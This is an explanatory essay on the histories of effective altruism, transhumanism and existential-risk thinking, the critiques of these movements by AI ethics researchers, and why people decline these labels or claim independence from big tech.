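# Why AI researchers decline the effective altruist, existential-risk and transhumanist labels, and what independence from big tech means

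## What are these movements, and what does someone deny by declining the label?

Effective altruism, transhumanism and the existential-risk community are three overlapping movements whose members hold strong views about artificial intelligence (AI). Effective altruists, or EAs, use evidence and calculation to decide how money and work can do the most good. Transhumanists think that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of body, mind and lifespan. People in the existential-risk community try to prevent human extinction and anything else that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and AI is one of their main worries.

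Many people who study the harms of AI say they don't belong to the effective altruist, existential-risk or transhumanist movements. Many also say they take no money from big tech, which usually means the largest technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These statements are hard to interpret because a label like "effective altruist" can refer to a set of ideas, a circle of people or a source of money, and someone can be connected to one of these without the others.

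### Transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 collection. In his essay *Transhumanism*, he wrote that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He proposed to achieve this through education, a better social environment and techniques of spiritual development, with no role for computers.

An organised movement took another thirty years to form. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 ("extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy). The institute's conferences and mailing list brought together people who had been pursuing life extension, cryonics or space colonies in separate groups. This account comes from *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the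 movement. In February 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, wrote to the institute's mailing list to launch the World Transhumanist Association, which he founded with David Pearce. Its aim, according to his *Announcement* (1998), was to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline".

Two months later, in a message about the *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), Bostrom gave the definition of transhumanism he had been using in conversation, which was that people "can and should" use technology to escape the limits of their biology and change what human life is like. This combines a forecast ("can") with a value judgement ("should"), so someone who says "I am not a transhumanist" may think that the technology will never work, or may think that it will work but that people should not use it.

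Bostrom recalls that in the mid-1990s the extropian mailing list drew some people who enjoyed the discussion but were "not necessarily joiners". The practice of taking part in these discussions without adopting the label is therefore at least thirty years old.

### Existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk also comes from Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether a bad outcome affects one person, a larger group or all of humankind. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover and terminal if they can't. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

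A world war fought with conventional weapons fails this test, in Bostrom's view, because humanity could eventually recover. He added that an endurable risk may still be very serious. But his scheme ranks permanence above suffering, and a reader who studies present harms may well object to that.

AI was on the list from the start, though not at the top. Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth. Superintelligence means AI that outclasses the best human brains in practically every discipline. In Bostrom's example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills the person who asked by turning all the matter in the solar system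 into a calculating device.

The word "potential" links the definition of existential risk to transhumanism. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. In one, the "crunch", human life continues but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity". On a literal reading, if a contented population could never alter its own biology, that would be a catastrophe on a par with extinction. But a researcher can fear that AI will kill everybody without having an opinion about posthumans, so she can consistently warn of extinction and decline the transhumanist label.

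### Effective altruism

Effective altruism has its root in an argument about famine. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) began with the refugees then starving in East Bengal and argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A weaker version of the principle requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Even this version obliges a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and save a drowning child at the cost of muddy clothes. Singer then argued that it makes no moral difference that the child is nearby or that nobody else is there to help. If so, people in rich countries do wrong when they buy clothes they do not need, and they have a duty to give the money to famine relief, though most people regard such giving as generosity.

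Singer's argument offers little help in choosing which charity deserves the money. In the mid-2000s, eight friends in the finance industry tried to work this out in their spare time, but the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can in 2009, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ord and MacAskill recalled in a 2016 conference keynote that it had 23 members at its launch.

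The effective altruism movement already existed when, in December 2011, seventeen people voted on a name for an umbrella charity and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The movement then took its name from the charity. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines it in two parts. The first, which MacAskill calls an intellectual project, is the use of evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, where "good" tentatively means everyone's wellbeing, counted equally. The second, which he calls a practical project or a social movement, is the use of those findings to try to improve the world.

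MacAskill's definition doesn't require effective altruists to accept any moral duty. He left duties out deliberately, partly so that people with very different moral views could take part, and 80 per cent of the movement's leaders in a 2015 survey agreed that the definition should not demand sacrifice. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, however, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism more as a duty or obligation, and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures are only suggestive. Someone who rejects the label could be rejecting either Singer's demanding claim, which many members seem to hold, or MacAskill's project, which doesn't include that claim.

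Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement now puts the most emphasis on AI safety, but that global health and development has for years received much more money.

### How people and ideas crossed over

Much of the exchange of people and ideas between these movements happened through the rationalist community, a network that formed around two blogs about clear thinking. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk, to February 2000. On that list Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how badly people reasoned. According to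 LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, he eventually decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research needed. He and the economist Robin Hanson, a regular of the extropian circle in the 1990s, were the main writers on the blog Overcoming Bias from November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there became the basis for LessWrong in 2009, and some of its first users came from SL4.

The other place where the movements overlapped was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that by about 2010 the institute's researchers had concluded that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than global catastrophes and AI, and the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Anders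 Sandberg, who worked there, had been another regular on the extropian list. The institute also helped to start Overcoming Bias.

Ord also worked at the institute. He told the LessWrong circle about GiveWell, which he described in the 2016 keynote as "a marriage made in heaven" for people who wanted to get quantitative about charity. Ideas also moved in the other direction. MacAskill told the same audience that he had thought Ord was "literally insane" when Ord told him in 2009 that he worried about existential risk. Ten years after that conversation, MacAskill counted support for technical AI safety research among the movement's significant achievements.

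In between, MacAskill had proposed the name "longtermism" for concern about the far future, in October 2017. He later defined it as the view that making the far future go better is among today's key moral priorities. ("Strong" longtermists say it is *the* key priority.) The usual argument is that if humanity has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting another billion years, its expected future is at least a million years, and the people who might live in that time vastly outnumber those alive now. If they count equally, even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. But people who give the far future no thought still have reason enough to worry about an event that would kill everyone alive today.

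Most of this history comes from the participants, who have some interest in a story where their friends and institutions matter. It is good evidence that a small number of people knew one another and carried ideas between groups, but much weaker evidence of what a given member believes today. A donor who buys malaria nets on GiveWell's advice, for example, may never have heard of the extropians. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres see the movements as more closely united, and treat seven of them, from transhumanism to longtermism, as one bundle, which they call TESCREAL.

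### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics and AI safety are research fields, and people belong to them by doing the work. AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI does to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, and who holds power over the technology. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI under control and prevent large-scale harm from it. Many people work in both fields. Someone who develops ways to inspect how a model reaches its decisions may use them to find out why it turns down loan applicants from one neighbourhood, or whether it is deceiving its operators. Effective altruists have funded a good deal of safety research, but a safety researcher need not be an effective altruist.

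### Belief, community and money

A person who declines one of these labels may be denying that she holds a belief, that she belongs to a community, or that she takes its money. Any one of these can easily be true without the others. A hypothetical researcher who tests AI models for dangerous abilities might think that AI could cause human extinction, yet have never been to an EA conference, have no friends in the movement and find its jargon tiresome. Her salary might still come from a grant by an EA funder such as Coefficient Giving. That funder was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and, according to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

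If the researcher says "I am not an effective altruist", she is right about her social life, but a journalist who looks up her grant may still feel misled. If she says she is "not an x-risk person" (x-risk is short for existential risk), she is right about the company she keeps but wrong about her own beliefs. If her funder drops her next year, she will lose the money but hold the same beliefs and still attend no conferences. She could make either statement in good faith, because nobody has told her whether a listener will take it to be about her funding, her beliefs or her social ties.

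Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism, while AFP describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it. Both can be true. His denial might concern membership or the ideas, and the statement alone does not make clear which. Members also disagree about what makes someone part of the movement. Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended an EA conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP that this is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". If that is right, belonging depends on sharing the values, and staying away from meetings is weak evidence that someone does not belong. People who share the ideas or the social circle but decline the name often go by "EA-adjacent". The name became a greater liability after the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had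 been a public face of the movement.

### Four ties to a company

"I take no money from big tech" is ambiguous, first about which companies it covers. A company that builds leading AI models may not count as big tech. Google is both, but a researcher with a grant from OpenAI or Anthropic might not consider the grant big tech money and so think the statement is true.

Financial ties also differ in kind. A grant pays for a piece of research, usually for a fixed period, and a researcher who wants another has to apply again. Employment, which includes part-time posts, consultancies and internships, pays the person, and an employer can often choose the topic and decide what gets published. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, now works for Anthropic. Equity means shares or options, which gain value as the company does. People can keep it for many years after leaving a job, or hold it without ever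 working for the company. Bankman-Fried, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Access is the easiest of the four ties to overlook. A company may let a researcher use its data, unreleased models or computing power without paying her. She can truthfully say she takes no money from the company, although her experiments would stop if it withdrew access. Full funding independence means freedom from all four ties (grants, jobs, shareholdings and access) wherever a company could use them to influence research. It does not cover everything an outsider might care about, such as Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

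## Why do many AI ethics researchers reject these movements?

AI ethics researchers who reject effective altruism and related movements in print tend to give one or more of four reasons. They argue that the movements descend from eugenics, that counting vast future populations makes living people look unimportant, that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is harming now, and that those who warned about dangerous AI went on to found the companies building it. These arguments don't depend on one another, and some have stronger evidence than others.

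### Descent from eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the historical argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, April 2024). Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after she left Google in 2020. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect that an AI able to improve itself will quickly become far more intelligent than humans, and cosmists want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Torres says the acronym began as shorthand, because a single sentence about Nick Bostrom had to mention nearly every movement on the list.

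In an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, for safety. Engineers can test a system with a specific application because they know what it should do, but AGI has no such specification. Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in the field still take the goal of building AGI for granted, and argue that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

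Torres traced the history in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru before the paper came out. The "first wave" of eugenicists wanted people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and everyone else to have fewer, so that the population would change over many generations. Some then asked why they should stop at perfecting humanity when they might be able to create a superior, posthuman species. Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's summary of the paper. Genetic engineering in the 1970s and talk of nanotechnology in the 1980s then suggested ways to change bodies directly, without generations of selective breeding. Torres calls this the "second wave" and dates modern transhumanism to its later years.

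Gebru connected transhumanists with AGI through Ben Goertzel, who published the first book on AGI with a collaborator in 2007 and also wrote a cosmist manifesto. She had long seen eugenicist undertones in AI research, and reading Goertzel convinced her that the link to eugenics was direct, because he wanted to use AGI to create posthumans. She also counts Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, among the believers, and DeepMind's explicit goal was to build AGI.

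Gebru and Torres criticise the movements' present conduct as well as their origins. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, repeats their claim that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups. In the conversation, Torres said that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a racist, and that Peter Singer had endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the argument to AI safety and adds that these utopian visions of humanity exclude Black and other marginalised people.

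The early history is the best-documented part of this critique. Huxley was a eugenicist, and a small number of people carried ideas from the extropians to Oxford and LessWrong. But a list of shocking examples can't establish that discriminatory attitudes are widespread. Torres described an early article on the subject as a catalogue of some of the more egregious cases, and said that once you start looking for such attitudes they "pop up everywhere". A determined search might well find them in any large group of academics and programmers, and Torres offered no comparison with philosophers or computer scientists outside the movements. Globaia also cautions in its summary that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

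The argument also depends heavily on the word "eugenics", which people recoil from largely because governments sterilised and killed people in its name. The transhumanist version is usually called "liberal eugenics", in contrast to the authoritarian programmes of the last century. Torres thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. That may be right, but it is a prediction about future policy, and Huxley's biography is poor evidence for it.

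Even a complete history linking these movements to eugenics would not show that their ideas are false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statisticians the concept of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. Whether an advanced AI could escape human control depends on how the AI works and who is running it. The history is better used to recheck inherited assumptions, such as the notion of intelligence that, according to *Whose Safety?*, the movements took from the first eugenicists and their ideas about IQ. Anyone can examine that assumption directly. The objection that nobody can properly test AGI doesn't depend on the history either.

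The fullest reply, the writer Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym picks out something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the shared premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it.

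This is a good objection to the acronym as a description of individuals. Gebru defends the grouping by saying that its members go to the same conferences and take part in each other's movements. That is evidence about their social circle more than their beliefs. Brennan is less persuasive when attacking Torres's own politics. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need intensive care. That's a fair question for Torres, but a critic of transhumanism need not share Torres's view of technology. Gebru, for example, calls herself a technologist and builds AI systems.

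James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, an essay they discussed on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They object that the acronym presents varied philosophies as a plot by Silicon Valley elites, and they want a left-wing futurism of their own. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is a transhumanist, so he has a stake in the dispute. He is also a counterexample to the idea that all transhumanists belong to the libertarian right.

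### Effective altruism as a "Trojan horse"

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives Hughes a different role. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and treats a 2002 strategy paper by Hughes as an important early step. In that paper, Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. Gleiberman thinks transhumanists then recast their project as a humanitarian one, in two ways.

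Transhumanists promoted their technologies partly by presenting them as charity. In 2002, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which then hoped to create superintelligent AI, asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. Aubrey de Grey argued in 2006 that research to cure ageing would add more healthy years than feeding the starving. Gleiberman considers emphasising danger a more effective strategy. By warning that AI might destroy humanity, transhumanists could look cautious while still asking for money to develop AI "safely". She calls this inoculation, because admitting a project's flaws in advance protects it from attack.

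Effective altruism then brought these ideas to a wider public. Newcomers hear that a dollar goes furthest when it helps distant people, for example by paying for malaria nets. Those who become more involved hear that people in the far future are also distant, and far more numerous, so the best cause is making AI safe. Gleiberman (2023) notes in a companion paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, that most of the public, the media and academia still think of effective altruism as a movement against global poverty.

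The philosopher Alice Crary reverses the usual chronology in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), writing that "Longtermism comes before not after EA". She points out that Yudkowsky had already used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, and that Bostrom had argued in 2003 for putting the far future first.

Gleiberman and Crary show that the ideas are continuous, but a Trojan horse also requires someone who meant to hide something, and the known history fits that badly. Crary's account leaves out GiveWell's founders, who were looking for good charities. MacAskill's disbelief when Ord first told him about existential risk would be odd if he were already secretly promoting the idea, and a movement that was only a disguise would hardly have spent more on global health than on AI. A simpler explanation is that some people joined because of malaria nets and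 others because of AI, and each group persuaded part of the other. Gleiberman's description of what newcomers encounter could still be accurate, even if nobody planned it.

### Counting future people

Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* is also the main target of the critics who object to the movements' values. He argued that starting to settle the nearby galaxies even one second earlier would allow more than 10²⁹ additional people to live. Extinction would prevent all of those lives and all later ones, so he concluded that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

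Torres cites an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could exist in the future, and compares it with the 1.3 billion people who now live in multidimensional poverty. If a project cut the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁸, an undetectable amount, it would save ten billion expected lives. That is more than seven times the number of people in poverty, so by this reasoning the project would do more good than ending poverty altogether.

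This result requires accepting that bringing a new person into existence does as much good as helping an existing person, that a benefit counts equally whenever it happens, and that multiplying by a probability still makes sense when the probability is almost zero. Critics reject one or more of these premises. Crary attacks the practice of adding up total wellbeing, which implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely tolerable is better than a smaller one living well. (Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion.) She also thinks that such abstract methods cannot detect many injustices, because one has to know an institution's history to see what is wrong with it. In an earlier essay, *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, she allows that effective altruists need not judge acts only by their consequences, but replies that this way of judging has shaped the movement's institutions.

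The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes a position between the two camps. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that they take long-term risks from AI seriously, that future people matter, and that people who want to do good should use evidence. What they reject is the framing, on three grounds:

- Forecasters start by assuming that AGI might arrive and end by treating it as a fixed fact. The question of which AI systems people want then gives way to the question of how to align the one that is coming.
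- The probabilities are opinions. Nobody has watched a thousand civilisations build AGI and counted the survivors, so a survey of experts collects personal judgements, and multiplying them by huge numbers makes them look more precise than they are.
- The calculation looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it has no place for a right that nobody may trade away. Dignity and justice lose out because they are hard to put in the formula.

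They add that a collapse might also begin with human rights violations that erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any threat. They think this path is about as plausible as misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but concede that showing this bias would take research. AlgorithmWatch's own work includes tests of the information chatbots give voters before elections and tools for assessing an AI system's effects on fundamental rights.

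Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on the extreme version of the arithmetic. Philosophers in these movements treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes and look for the flaw in them. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people. Those who worry about AI generally see a substantial chance that it will cause disaster within decades. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement with Torres is factual, because worrying about AI makes sense if it might kill everyone within thirty years, but otherwise climate change deserves more of the worry.

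A second calculation supports Brennan. Loi and colleagues mention a published estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 is about 5 per cent. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today would be 400 million. This figure excludes future people, so the objection to longtermist values doesn't affect it, but the objection about made-up probabilities still applies. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000. A critic who wants to lower the priority of extinction therefore has to argue about the probability rather than moral philosophy.

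Still, Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists act on some of their ethical conclusions, whereas most academic ethicists ignore theirs once they leave the classroom. Brennan says the danger comes from acting on them. Members of both movements talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past some point. By Brennan's account, everyone stops at a different point and nobody can quite explain why, which will not reassure people who fear that someone else's calculation will go against them.

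### Distraction from present harms

Critics say longtermists change what other people pay attention to, which is the main way their views could do harm if they are wrong about what matters. Public attention and money for research and regulation are limited, so if warnings of extinction take up a large share, less is left for people whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of a crime or refused a loan.

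A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a later article on how the public should assess such risks, the editorial called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive". Gebru recalled that when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about her concerns over language models, he dismissed them as minuscule compared with his own. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records a related charge that elites dwell on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

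Loi and colleagues explain that companies might welcome the distraction because worrying about extinction costs them nothing in the near term. If AI stays under control, they keep their profits, and if it wipes out humanity, profits no longer matter. Rules against discrimination or wasteful energy use, however, would cost them money now. A weakness of this explanation is that some people who fear extinction call for measures that would ruin AI companies, such as Yudkowsky's indefinite pause.

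The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

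Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising AI's perceived capability of causing it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how that concern changed compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

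| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

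Six of the seven estimates count against the distraction argument, though only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in May, is some evidence for distraction. It narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential disaster, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

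*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that talk of extinction crowds out the public's other worries. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and the risks to jobs and children were the most effective. This also suggests that AI ethics researchers have chosen a more persuasive subject than existential risk.

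We can't infer from these results what happens to grants or legislation. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem cannot spend it on another. They also saw only a handful of headlines in one sitting, while a government minister may hear the same warning from advisers for years. Hoes qualified the finding in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

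The critics' evidence on policy mostly shows that effective altruists had access to lawmakers. Loi and colleagues describe how a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, placed Max Katz in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. To show that this access distracted the senators from present harms, the critics would also need to know which harms the senators would otherwise have discussed, and Loi and colleagues don't say.

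*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The article also argues that the usual contrast between distant and immediate harms fails to capture what AI may do to the global South, where disinformation campaigns in countries such as Kenya were doing damage before large language models existed.

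### Building what they warned about

Gebru's remaining argument is about what people in these movements did. She made it in a 2022 essay for *Wired* and again in the Truthdig conversation, where she described a cycle. DeepMind set out to build AGI with money from Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others founded OpenAI, saying they wanted AGI to benefit everyone. OpenAI then became dependent on Microsoft. Some of OpenAI's staff, who in Gebru's telling found the company insufficiently committed to effective altruism, left to found Anthropic with hundreds of millions of dollars from rich supporters of these ideas, above all Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and founded another AI company, xAI.

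Each time, people who said that AGI might be catastrophic responded by starting another company to build it. Gleiberman adds that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, which, in her view, started an industry-wide race to build larger models. She quotes the *Wired* essay on the dangers of those models, which include child pornography, entrenched stereotypes and mass disinformation. The conclusion is that people trying to make AI safe made it more dangerous, and that researchers who want less harm should keep their distance from them.

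People worried about AI helped to found these companies, but it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. The usual defence is that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, so it was better for careful people to get there first. Gleiberman replies that this assumes what it needs to prove. A society could decide not to build a technology, and every new company that enters the race "because it is inevitable" makes the technology more likely to be built. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that Google and its rivals would have moved slowly if OpenAI had never existed. Without some estimate of that, no one can say how much of the race these founders caused.

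It is also unclear how much the movements as a whole are to blame. Gebru sees those who promise an AI utopia and those who fear an AI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. That describes Musk well but not Yudkowsky, who has spent years asking people to stop building advanced AI. Unlike the other three arguments, this one becomes stronger if AI could kill everyone, because founding another AI company would then be a worse mistake. A researcher can therefore accept it while fearing extinction as much as any effective altruist.

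Gebru also had a practical reason. A decade earlier, she said, the people who worried about superintelligence were a fringe that other AI researchers could laugh at or avoid. After they moved to the forefront of the field's funding and its largest new companies, she came to feel that they were preventing her from doing her job, and she decided to make a public statement about them.

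## Why do many people who fear an AI catastrophe also decline the name?

Gebru turned against effective altruism because she thinks its priorities are wrong. But many people who share the movement's biggest worry, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, also won't call themselves effective altruists, including some who have taken its pledges or worked for charities it funds. People who quietly drop a label seldom publish papers about it, so the fullest explanations come from arguments on the movement's own web forum, which mostly attract people who still care enough to argue.

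It is unclear how common this is. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70 per cent leaned left, 69 per cent were male and the average age was 32. Because the respondents were people in the movement, the survey can't show what share of AI safety researchers belong to it, or how many of those who do would admit it to a stranger.

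### Disagreement and disappointment

A person can fear AI and still dislike effective altruist ethics. The Economist's editors took roughly this position in *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader that the Hindustan Times reprinted. They praise effective altruists for predicting the rapid progress of AI and agree that the technology is risky, but complain that the movement turns ethics into an optimisation problem and gives too little weight to keeping promises or looking after one's family. The two views are compatible because people can want protection from a dangerous machine without holding a theory of the greatest good.

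Other people object to what the movement has done about AI. An activist with PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, identifies less with effective altruism because they found much of the movement hostile to public campaigning and "way too corrupted by the AI industry", and because PauseAI wants supporters who don't accept all of the movement's ideas. The activist still endorses the movement's principles and explains the connection when somebody asks.

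At Anthropic the disagreement may run the other way. Many effective altruists think it is an open question whether anybody should try to build AGI, but Anthropic has already decided to try. One forum member thought this was a better explanation than any scandal for why Anthropic's staff keep their distance from the movement. The name can therefore put off people who are building AI as well as those who want to stop it.

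Some people left because they felt let down. One had promoted the movement since 2012, then came to believe that a writer popular with its members was sympathetic to racist ideas. They raised this with staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, found the response very weak, and became "EA-adjacent". Readers replied that the charge against the writer was wrong. Another early supporter, who joined when members talked almost entirely about global poverty, complained that the movement had "gone from tuberculosis to transhumanism". This supporter liked many transhumanist ideas but thought AGI was a long way off, and felt that members no longer listened to anyone who said so.

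### Identities built on forecasts

People may also decline a label for reasons unrelated to the movement's conduct. In one forum post, a member sympathetic to longtermism advised others not to call themselves longtermists because the name ties a person's identity to claims that may turn out to be false.

On this account, longtermism rests on four beliefs. Two are moral: future people matter, and they don't matter less because they will live later. The other two are the factual beliefs that the future could be enormous and that people alive today can predictably improve it. New evidence or a better argument could overturn either factual belief, and the member thought that most effective altruists who reject longtermism doubt that people can predictably improve the future. A person who has spent years as "a longtermist" will find it harder to change course if one of these beliefs turns out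 to be wrong.

The member drew a comparison with a hypothetical American who realised in 2012 that her donations would do more good in poor countries than at home. She would hardly have called herself a "poor-country-ist", but she might have called herself an effective altruist. If she later learned that Americans needed the money most, she could have changed her giving and kept the name, because an identity based on a question can last when the answer changes.

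The second danger is that people who adopt a group's name may also adopt its other opinions. Somebody may believe that future people matter and that engineered pandemics are the greatest threat to them. If she calls herself a longtermist, and most longtermists she meets worry about AI, she may drift towards their view without examining it. The member suggested that people state the belief instead, for example "I think existential risks are real, and the biggest is engineered pandemics".

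Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that atheism is also open to refutation, yet few people think atheists should avoid the word. The same reader found that being known as a rationalist improved their thinking, because critics could hold them to the standard the name implies. Another argued that "effective altruist" is no safer, because the movement has settled on four answers: well-tested aid to poor countries, animal welfare, preventing extreme pandemics and making AI safe. Some effective altruists replied that they don't accept all four. The reader who had listed them then asked whether anybody knew an effective altruist who strongly rejected all four, and that point is hard to dismiss. By the member's own test, a careful person has some reason to decline both names, however likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is.

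A Finnish writer also gave up the transhumanist label, although he still thought many transhumanist ideals were good. He explained on LessWrong that he treats an identity as a description that should help predict what he will do. He calls himself Finnish because he is a citizen, has always lived in Finland and speaks the language. He no longer did anything for transhumanism, so the label had become inaccurate. Similarly, he likes museums and is glad that somebody runs them, but he doesn't consider himself a museum person.

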